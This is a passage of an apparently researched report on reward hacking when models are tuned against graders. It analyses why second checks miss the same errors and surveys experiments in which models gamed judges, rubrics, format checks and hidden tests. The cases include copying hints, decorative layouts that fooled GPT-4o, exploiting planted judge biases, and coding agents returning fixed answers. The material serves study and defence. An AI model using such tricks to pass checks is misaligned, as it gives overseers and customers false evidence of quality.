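These results show that no monitor can be reliable in every world that fits the grader's verdicts, but a monitor may still work well in the actual one. They also assume that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond those verdicts. A lawyer who has read the framework agreement does know more, and can rule out one of the two worlds after seeing a single answer.

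An older theorem, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), has a similar structure. The paper considers a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be faulty, but so may the reward for any other activity, such as baking cakes. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can learn nothing about the true reward from the observed one. The paper therefore recommends stating exactly how the two rewards are related before trying to design a better robot.

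People often have such knowledge without writing it down. The training record showed OpenPipe's model putting all 16 words into every Connections group, but only someone who knew that a group has four words could recognize the error. Similarly, software could easily flag that the insurer's model gives the same reply to nearly every question. This is suspicious because contracts differ, which is a fact about the task that does not come from the grader. Anyone who knows the shop's policy could just as easily spot the refund answers with "not" removed.

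The detector built by Wang and colleagues needs outside knowledge to identify hacks. It computes a gradient for each answer, compresses it into a short list of numbers, and sorts the answers into two groups by gradient similarity. This grouping doesn't identify which group contains the hacks, so an expert reads 16 examples from each group to label them. The researchers used a strong language model as the expert. On logic and programming tasks, the detector then reached about 80 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed hacks and false alarms. A customer of a closed model could not use the detector on the tuned model because it requires access to the weights.

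### A grader that checks two digits

Moya and colleagues also tested their theory on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121121 becomes 122112122112. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the grader checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are correct and whose first ten are not. A model that copies the hint gets full marks for a wrong answer.

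The researchers first trained the model on examples of all three behaviours: solving the problem, copying the hint, and giving an answer that the grader rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. For the final test, they sampled four answers to each of 32 prompts with combinations of rules and digits that had not appeared in training.

| On test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
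|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The figures after training are averages over five runs, all of which moved in the same direction. Using the same split as before, we can attribute a gain of about 7 percentage points in correct answers to higher acceptance, and a loss of about 35 points to the shift towards copied hints. A customer who tested the model on these new prompts with the training grader would have seen a score of over 99 percent.

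The model did not discover the trick by itself. Before GRPO began, most of its accepted answers were already wrong, and the test prompts contained the same kind of hint as the training prompts. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify a trick the model already uses, here within 320 sampled answers, but not how often a customer's model would find one. With a second starting mixture, correctness similarly fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent. When training also included correctness labels from audits, the model learned to solve the problems instead.

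### A reward for formatting alone

A smaller experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct without teaching it a trick beforehand. Its questions came from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. The model was prompted to work through each problem and put its final answer between tags. The grader gave full marks for using the tags, whatever number was inside them.

The experimenter trained the model on 100 problems and evaluated it on 50 others. On the evaluation problems, the share of replies with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number in each reply, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, the format score was already 0.967 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. At the end, the grader accepted every reply, though about 97.5 percent of them were wrong. The decline was visible only because the experimenter measured accuracy by a different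 rule from the one used in training.

No company would deliberately use a grader this crude for mathematics, but many graders include a format check. In another run, the reward weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325, and correct formatting rose from 0.390 to 0.838. The format check did no apparent harm when the reward also depended on accuracy.

A third reward looked more like one a customer might choose. It required the correct number inside the tags, so it rejected correct answers without tags. The score on evaluation problems rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but this overstated the gain in mathematical ability because the share of replies with tags also rose, from 0.417 to 0.890. Among replies with tags, the proportion correct rose only from about 24 to 30 percent.

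These results all come from single runs of a very small model, so the exact figures could change with another random seed. The fall in accuracy under the format-only reward is too large and steady to be easily explained by chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. For a final comparison on 50 test problems, the experimenter took each model's most probable reply instead of a random sample and had a separate model grade the answers. The model trained to put the correct number inside the tags got 24 right, and the untrained model got 23.

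## How often a second check misses the same errors

A customer who marks the answers by a second rule may catch errors that the grader accepts. If the grader and the second check each miss 10 percent of wrong answers, more than 8 percent can still get past both, because some errors are hard for almost any check to spot. If the two checks missed errors independently, only 1 percent would get past both.

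### Why the miss rates do not multiply

Nearly every check will catch a reply in the wrong language, but many will miss a fluent reply that drops "not" from a refund rule. An error that got past the grader is more likely to be hard to catch, so the next check is more likely to miss it too.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the finished versions vote on each output. We can apply their result to two checks that a customer builds separately but in the same way, where θ is the chance that a check built that way misses a given kind of error.

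1. For any one kind of error, both checks miss with probability θ × θ = θ².
2. Over the whole mix of errors, both miss with probability E[θ²], where E is the average over all errors.
3. By the definition of variance, E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two miss rates gives E[θ]². Var(θ) measures how much the kinds of error differ in difficulty. It is zero only if they are all equally hard, so in practice multiplying underestimates how often both checks miss the same error.

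Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, of which 100 are of kinds that are hard to catch and 900 are of easy kinds. Each check misses a hard error with probability 0.91 and an easy one with probability 0.01. On average, the grader misses 91 hard errors and 9 easy ones, or 10 percent of the total. The second check also misses about 83 of those 91 hard errors and almost none of the 9 easy ones, so about 8.3 percent of all the errors get past both checks. In the formula, multiplying the two miss rates accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and the variance accounts for the other 7.3.

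The second check therefore misses 83 percent of the errors the grader missed, compared with 10 percent of all errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives this conditional rate as E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], which here is 0.10 + 0.73.

These figures assume that the customer built two separate checks. Rerunning the grader's code would miss 100 percent of the errors that the grader missed. In this example, a new check that copies the grader's reference answers or rubric will usually miss between 83 and 100 percent of them.

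Even modest differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, a program fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10 percent of programs fail. A majority vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold.

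### Checks built in different ways

A customer can also build the second check by another method, so that it finds different errors hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. If θ_A is the grader's chance of missing a given kind of error and θ_B is the second check's, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

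The covariance takes the place of the variance. It is positive if errors that are hard for the grader to catch also tend to be hard for the second check. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, which happens when errors that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other. Both checks then miss the same error less often than independent checks would.

The table keeps the earlier numbers, so each check still misses 10 percent of errors, and changes only how far their hard kinds overlap.

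| Share of the grader's hard errors that are also hard for the second check | Both miss | Second check misses, if the grader missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 83% |
| Half | 4.2% | 42% |
| A tenth | 1.0% | 10% |
| None | 0.2% | 2% |

A customer who knew only that each check misses 10 percent of errors could not tell which row applied.

Negative covariance occurs in practice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs, then asked 27 computer science students to look for them by reading the code and 36 others to do so by running tests. In one program, 94 percent of the testers missed a fault that only 15 percent of the code readers missed. Another fault was missed by 81 percent of the readers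 but only 28 percent of the testers.

For that program, the average reader missed 44.0 percent of the faults and the average tester 49.3 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a 21.7 percent chance that a reader and a tester would both miss a fault, but the fault-by-fault figures give 17.9 percent. Two readers would both miss 25.3 percent and two testers 32.9 percent. In the other program, the covariance between reader and tester miss rates was slightly positive, and a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9 percent, compared with 19.4 percent from multiplying. With only eight faults in each program, another set of faults could easily have changed the sign of the covariance. Still, in both programs, one check of each type missed fewer faults than two of the same type.

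### What training does to the miss rate

The calculations so far treat the mix of errors as fixed, but training changes it. The grader rewards only the errors it misses, so those errors become more common. The table shows how this affects the original example, in which the errors that are hard for the grader to catch are also hard for the second check. It assumes that each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of error by the grader's chance of accepting it, though real training is less regular.

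| | Hard kinds, as a share of the model's errors | Second check misses, of all errors | Second check misses, of errors the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 83% |
| After one round | 91% | 83% | 90.9% |
| After two rounds | 99.9% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

A customer might test the second check before training by collecting wrong answers from the untuned model and counting how many the check misses. The measured miss rate of 10 percent would be correct for those answers, but the tuned model produces a different mix of errors, weighted toward those the grader has rewarded. If 200 of the tuned model's accepted answers are wrong, the customer would expect the check to miss 20 of them, but it would miss about 182.

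If the second check shares only half of the grader's hard kinds of error, its miss rate after training is harder to predict. The average would be about 46 percent, but a model may end up using a single trick, as the Hacker News title writer did when it gave every post the same headline. The check would then miss 91 percent of the errors if that trick was one of the shared kinds, and 1 percent if it wasn't.

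In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models from different companies review the judge's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the rubric criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. The share of these new credits that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39 percent early in training to 65 percent by the end. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, so better graders can prevent the rise.

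Training favours accepted answers that are already common, so as hacked answers become more common, training can also reinforce them more. In Moya and colleagues' mathematical model, an opposing effect can outweigh this one if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour them over accepted errors.

### Programs that failed together

The classic test of independence is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing the project with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests.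 The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, calculates from the same data that about 127 shared failures would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

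About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

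The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and former students of his argued that the programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments, and that the critics had never tested for independence. They added that a NASA-led team had since reached the same conclusion using 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

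They also warn in their reply that the people who write the tests may well make the same mistakes as the programmers. In one study they cite, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They gave five agents, running 23 different models, the original specification and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

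Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they came from different agents or were written in different programming languages. Among 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

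Both experiments used the same small problem, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a customer's task. But the experiments do show that people or models can make the same errors without communicating, because the same parts of a task are difficult for all of them.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

For a customer who uses a model judge, the most relevant evidence compares the answers of different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time,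 compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A customer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one will therefore usually get fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more likely to match the mistakes of other strong models.

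A judge that works out its own answer to each question and accepts any reply that matches will accept a wrong reply only if it has made the same mistake. Suppose it also fails half of the questions the tuned model fails, and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60 percent of those. The agreement rate is then 60 percent, but the judge accepts only 30 percent of the model's wrong replies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others in this way, the marking overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

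*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of about 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If the models' errors were independent, there would almost certainly be no question that all of them missed, even if each model had failed 70 percent of the test. On one of the 160 questions, all 37 models chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. On some of these questions, the models may have been right and the reference answer wrong.

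Newer models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote.

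These studies measure how often models give the same wrong answers to exam questions. Judging an answer against a rubric is a different task, and none of the models compared had been trained to satisfy a particular grader, so the agreement rates are not estimates of θ for a customer's own checks. They do show that changing the judge does not guarantee independence.

### Several graders in training

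A developer can build the extra checks into the training reward instead of saving them for acceptance. Early work on this used reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to predict how good an answer is. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) and found that they reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Ensembles did better when their members had separate pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage.

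We can see from the formula why adding graders helps less and less. If an answer earns the reward only when all *n* graders accept it, and the graders are built alike, an error gets through with probability E[θⁿ]. In the running example, ten graders would still let through 3.9 percent of errors, whereas ten independent graders would let through one in ten billion. Almost all the errors that get through are of the hard kind, so training would reinforce those.

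More recent work has moved from reward models to model judges that use rubrics, and these judges also resemble one another in their errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria that each judge wrongly credited by type of mistake. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. For both judges, about a third of the mistakes came from giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. This suggests that a stronger judge lowers θ for every kind of error but that the same kinds remain hardest to catch, although similar proportions do not prove that the two judges would miss the same individual errors.

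### What a partly independent check still adds

A second check can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on diverse software, reports clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement on its size. The formula gives the size of the gain for checks whose θ is known. In the running example, adding a second check built like the grader cuts the share of errors missed from 10 to 8.3 percent. If no kind of error is hard for both checks, the share falls to 0.2 percent.

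Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two checks of type A would together miss as many errors, on average, as two checks of type B, then one of each will miss no more than that, and usually fewer. This holds even if the covariance is positive. A customer who can run two equally good checks therefore loses nothing, on average, by making them different.

In the experiment with coding agents, Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove the shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

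A majority vote is often the wrong way to combine verdicts from acceptance checks. When most checks miss a kind of error, adding more voters makes the wrong verdict more likely. In the running example, a majority vote of three similar checks misses 9.8 percent of errors, barely better than one check. Rejecting an answer when any of the three objects lowers that to 7.5 percent, but also rejects more correct answers.

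A weak check may still expose a trick, because the customer does not need to catch every error to decide against deploying a model. Suppose the grader accepts 1,000 answers from the tuned model, of which 200 are wrong, and the second check misses 91 percent of the wrong answers but rejects the other 18. If it also rejects 2 percent of the 800 correct answers, the customer has 34 rejected answers to read, and more than half of them are real errors. A customer who looks only at the 96.6 percent pass rate may well deploy the model.

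## Experiments in which models passed shared judges, rubrics and tests

The miss rates in those examples are invented. To measure real ones, researchers have scored the same answers twice, once with the check the model had to pass and once with another. How useful the second score is depends on whether the two checks share a judge model, a rubric or tests. The training experiments all use open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are probably smaller than the closed models that customers tune through OpenAI or Google. The coding studies use commercial agents without further training. None of these studies follows a paying customer's model from the fine-tuning grader into production.

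### A formatting style that GPT-4o marked as correct

Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking that was found by accident. Su was training models to answer factual questions, solve mathematics problems and decline to answer when a question had no answer. Su trained each of four open models with four different mixes of rewards, for 16 runs in total. GPT-4o graded the factual answers by comparing them with reference answers, using the long grading instructions that OpenAI had written for its SimpleQA test. The training questions came from HotpotQA, another public collection. SimpleQA's own questions never appeared in training, but GPT-4o also graded the models' replies to those.

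Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the remaining one, Su trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. GPT-4o accepted around 5 percent of this model's SimpleQA replies for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its acceptance rate rose to about 95 percent, while the model's HotpotQA score rose from about 30 to 95 percent.

Su then took the final model's replies to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions and searched them for the reference answers. GPT-4o accepted 47 of the replies (31.3 percent), but only 10 (6.7 percent) contained the reference answer. About 40 of the 47 accepted replies did not contain it. Before training, GPT-4o had accepted 5.3 percent of replies, and 8.0 percent had contained the reference answer. Training therefore raised the acceptance rate about sixfold without increasing the share of replies that contained the reference answer.

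The 95 percent peak comes from the training curve. Su doesn't explain why the final figure is so much lower, or say how many replies contained the reference answer at the peak. A word search can also miss a correct paraphrase, though SimpleQA's answers are short enough that this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The model had learned to lay out its replies with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", which it filled with made-up material. On HotpotQA, 59 percent of its replies contained headings, compared with at most 22 percent in any other run.

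Su had GPT-4o mark the same SimpleQA replies five times to check whether the judge was erratic. It accepted between 32 and 34 percent each time, and 95 to 97 percent of replies got the same mark in all five rounds, so a majority vote would have changed almost nothing.

Su tested whether layout alone could raise the score by having GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing replies without changing the answers, then scoring them again. Su repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model doing the rewriting.

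| Model and test | Original replies accepted | After GPT-4o's rewrite | After the newer model's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Reward-hacking model, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Reward-hacking model, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The untrained model's SimpleQA score more than tripled. Su argues that the reward-hacking model's style was already close to the best for this judge, since rewriting lowered its score. That explanation fits three of the four comparisons but not the ten-point gain on SimpleQA. The rewriting may also have improved a few answers, and Su doesn't report searching the rewritten text for the reference answers.

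Su later replaced the judge's instructions with five lines telling it to check only whether two answers mean the same thing, and removed the randomness from its marking. The problem has not come back in many further runs. This is encouraging, but the old judge had also caused no visible trouble in 15 of 16 runs. Su still uses one judge for both training and evaluation, so while a jump from 5 to 95 percent is hard to overlook, a trick that adds five points might be mistaken for progress.

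### Biases planted in a judge

Su had to work out afterwards what GPT-4o was rewarding. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting the bias themselves. (This is a different group from the one that built the gradient detector.) They rewarded the model with

ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

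where the bonus was 1 if a reply had a chosen feature and 0 if it did not. The feature was a set of favoured words, a blessing, praise for the reply itself or a particular layout. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could tell when the model began to chase the bonus at its expense.

Qwen3-4B was trained in eight runs, which tested each feature once on general instructions and once on medical questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight. In those runs, the total reward kept rising after the ordinary score levelled off or began to fall.

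Hacking began much sooner with some features than with others, at steps 91 and 116 for favoured words but at steps 460 and 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues link the delay to how often a feature appeared in good replies early in training. If good replies already tended to contain the favoured words, training reinforced the words along with the quality. Six runs are too few to settle this, but if the explanation is right, a model first exploits the blind spots that most resemble good work, which are also the ones a reviewer is most likely to excuse.

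The researchers then tested the trained models on benchmarks with no planted bonus. The figures below are for the models trained on general instructions. IFBench tests whether a model follows verifiable instructions, and Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of replies.

| Training reward | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
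| With bonus for favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| With bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The self-praising model did worst on IFBench and best on Arena-Hard. Its lead over the untrained model on Arena-Hard was tiny, but anyone relying on that benchmark would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave high scores to the same habits. If so, a judge that played no part in training had a similar blind spot.

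On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the models trained with bonuses for favoured words and for blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model's 42.8. A model trained on the ordinary score alone scored 47.4. A customer who compared the tuned model only with the untrained one would see a small improvement and would not know that, without hacking, the score would have been three or four points higher.

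A bonus this large and simple is probably easier to exploit than most natural biases. The experiment is better evidence of how judge bias affects training than of how often this happens in practice.

### The same rubric with stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at the data and evaluation company Scale AI, kept the rubric and changed the judge. In their medical experiment, as the section on miss rates described, three stronger models acting as reviewers rejected a growing share of the new credit that a weak judge gave. The researchers call this share the exploitation rate and weight each criterion as the rubric does:

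exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure that counts every criterion the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new. Mahmoud and colleagues count only newly gained credit, so a rate of 65 percent on their measure does not mean that 65 percent of the whole reward is undeserved.

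| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The main experiments trained a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the medical experiment with 14 and 32 billion parameter versions, the rate under GPT-4o-mini again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models earned more credit from the reviewers overall, but the undeserved share of their new credit was as large as the 7 billion parameter model's.

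Testing the judge before training would have given only a mild warning. On answers from the untuned model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reviewers on 83 percent of medical criteria and wrongly credited about 10 percent. A customer might well have accepted those figures for a cheap judge.

The reviewers are also language models, and the researchers compared them with human experts on 100 medical and 100 scientific prompts. Each reviewer and gpt-oss-120B had an F1 score of about 80 percent, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Human experts might therefore side with either gpt-oss-120B or the reviewers when the two disagree, and part of the 15 to 28 percent for gpt-oss-120B may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. Such disagreement can't easily explain the rise under GPT-4o-mini, since neither the judge nor the reviewers changed during training.

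HealthBench was a further check on the medical runs. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The model trained with gpt-oss-120B improved until about step 350 and kept its gain.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

A stronger judge using the same rubric still misses flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model they had trained with gpt-oss-120B. The three reviewers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared its answers side by side with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

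The reversal happened on individual prompts as well as in the totals. On 304 of 432 prompts, a majority of the reviewers chose the tuned model's answer when they had the rubric and the untrained model's answer when they did not. A customer who switched from gpt-oss-120B to these three stronger judges but kept the old rubric would have concluded that training had clearly succeeded.

Without the rubric, the reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The tuned model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. Its overall score fell by about one point, and its answers were 2.8 times as long as before. With the weaker training judge, the overall score fell by about 2.3 points.

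The researchers suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, while only 8.6 percent was for avoiding a fault or for statements that the judge had to check for truth. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble.

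During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Weighted by each group's share of the rubric, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracts about 0.2. The model could therefore raise its score by covering more material, even if it added a few false statements. Longer answers contained more false claims, but Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

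Even for the judgments "without the rubric", the reviewers had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is sensible guidance for medical advice, but it favours the kind of answer that the untrained model gave. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on the criteria, but it doesn't prove which verdict is right, because no doctor compared the two sets of answers.

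### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which comes partly from an internship project at ByteDance, found the same reversal and attributes it to adding up the points for each criterion, as most rubrics do. A wrong answer can then outscore a right one. Suppose the shop's rubric for refund questions gives four points for the right decision and one point for each of six helpful details. A reply with the wrong decision and all six details scores 6 out of 10, while a correct one-line reply scores 4.

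The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from the public collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from a company outside the training process, scored the replies in two ways. The first score, called coverage, uses HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. The second uses criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

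| Reward in training | Coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With ordinary addition, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the physicians' score fell by more than half. The same judge produced both scores from the same replies, so only the criteria can explain the difference. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the tuned model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

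The researchers also edited the untrained model's replies to see how the changes affected the reward score. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording could change it. A customer could run this kind of experiment before training begins.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while making the replies 42 percent shorter in training recovered almost none. Summing the criteria is therefore part of the problem, but it does not seem to be all of it, since even the best alternative stayed 17 points below the untrained model. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, which left nothing to sum, the physicians' score was still only 36.9. This is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation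 that important faults are missing from the rubrics.

In the same study, an evaluation judge from the training judge's model family also found a loss on the physicians' criteria, but a smaller one. The share of these criteria on which this judge passed the reply and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. The tuned model had become better at passing judges related to the one that trained it.

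Judges from different companies can disagree about whether training improved a model. When two judges compared the science models' replies without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2 percent of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna, from OpenAI, preferred it in 90.3 percent. In creative writing, both judges almost always preferred the tuned model, and its score on criteria held out from training rose by 16 points. The researchers have no firm explanation for this exception.

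### Hidden tests from the same suite

The programming benchmark *EvilGenie* used 154 difficult contest problems and hid a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. An agent could read, run and edit the rest. Because the visible and hidden tests came from the same suite, any kind of input the test writers neglected was likely to be missing from both.

The hidden tests caught only half of the shortcuts that passed the visible tests. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code, then running Claude Sonnet 4, often submitted what the researchers call heuristic solutions. One type tries every possibility for small inputs and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Most of these programs failed the visible tests. Six passed them, including the three mentioned earlier that also passed the hidden tests.

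Six programs are far too few to estimate a miss rate reliably. Nine other problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. On those problems, each of the three agents produced one program that contained stored answers and passed every test, including the hidden ones.

Hidden tests also raised false alarms. Of the fourteen programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or had overlooked an unusual case.

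Model judges, which read the problem and the program but not the tests, did better than the hidden tests. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate solution. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. A judge that reads the code can see the line that returns 0 for every large input, even if no test reveals it.

The comparison makes the judges look somewhat better than they are. People reviewed only 27 problems, almost all of them because an automated method had flagged them, so a hack that every method missed would have counted as legitimate. Contest programs are also short, and in a separate evaluation on longer tasks, which the paper cites, a GPT-5 judge missed about 17 percent of hacks. Nobody had trained these agents to get past these judges, either.

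*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but wrong changes to software. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had correctly described the defect. A company that stored only the verdicts would have lost those 16 warnings.

### Code that passes the tests and fails review

Software maintainers apply standards that their projects' tests do not check. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems scored by automated tests. It gave four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects 296 changes written by AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

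Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent. METR divided the approval rate for AI changes by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent approval would get an adjusted score of 50. Even the adjusted maintainer scores averaged 24 points lower than the automated ones. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

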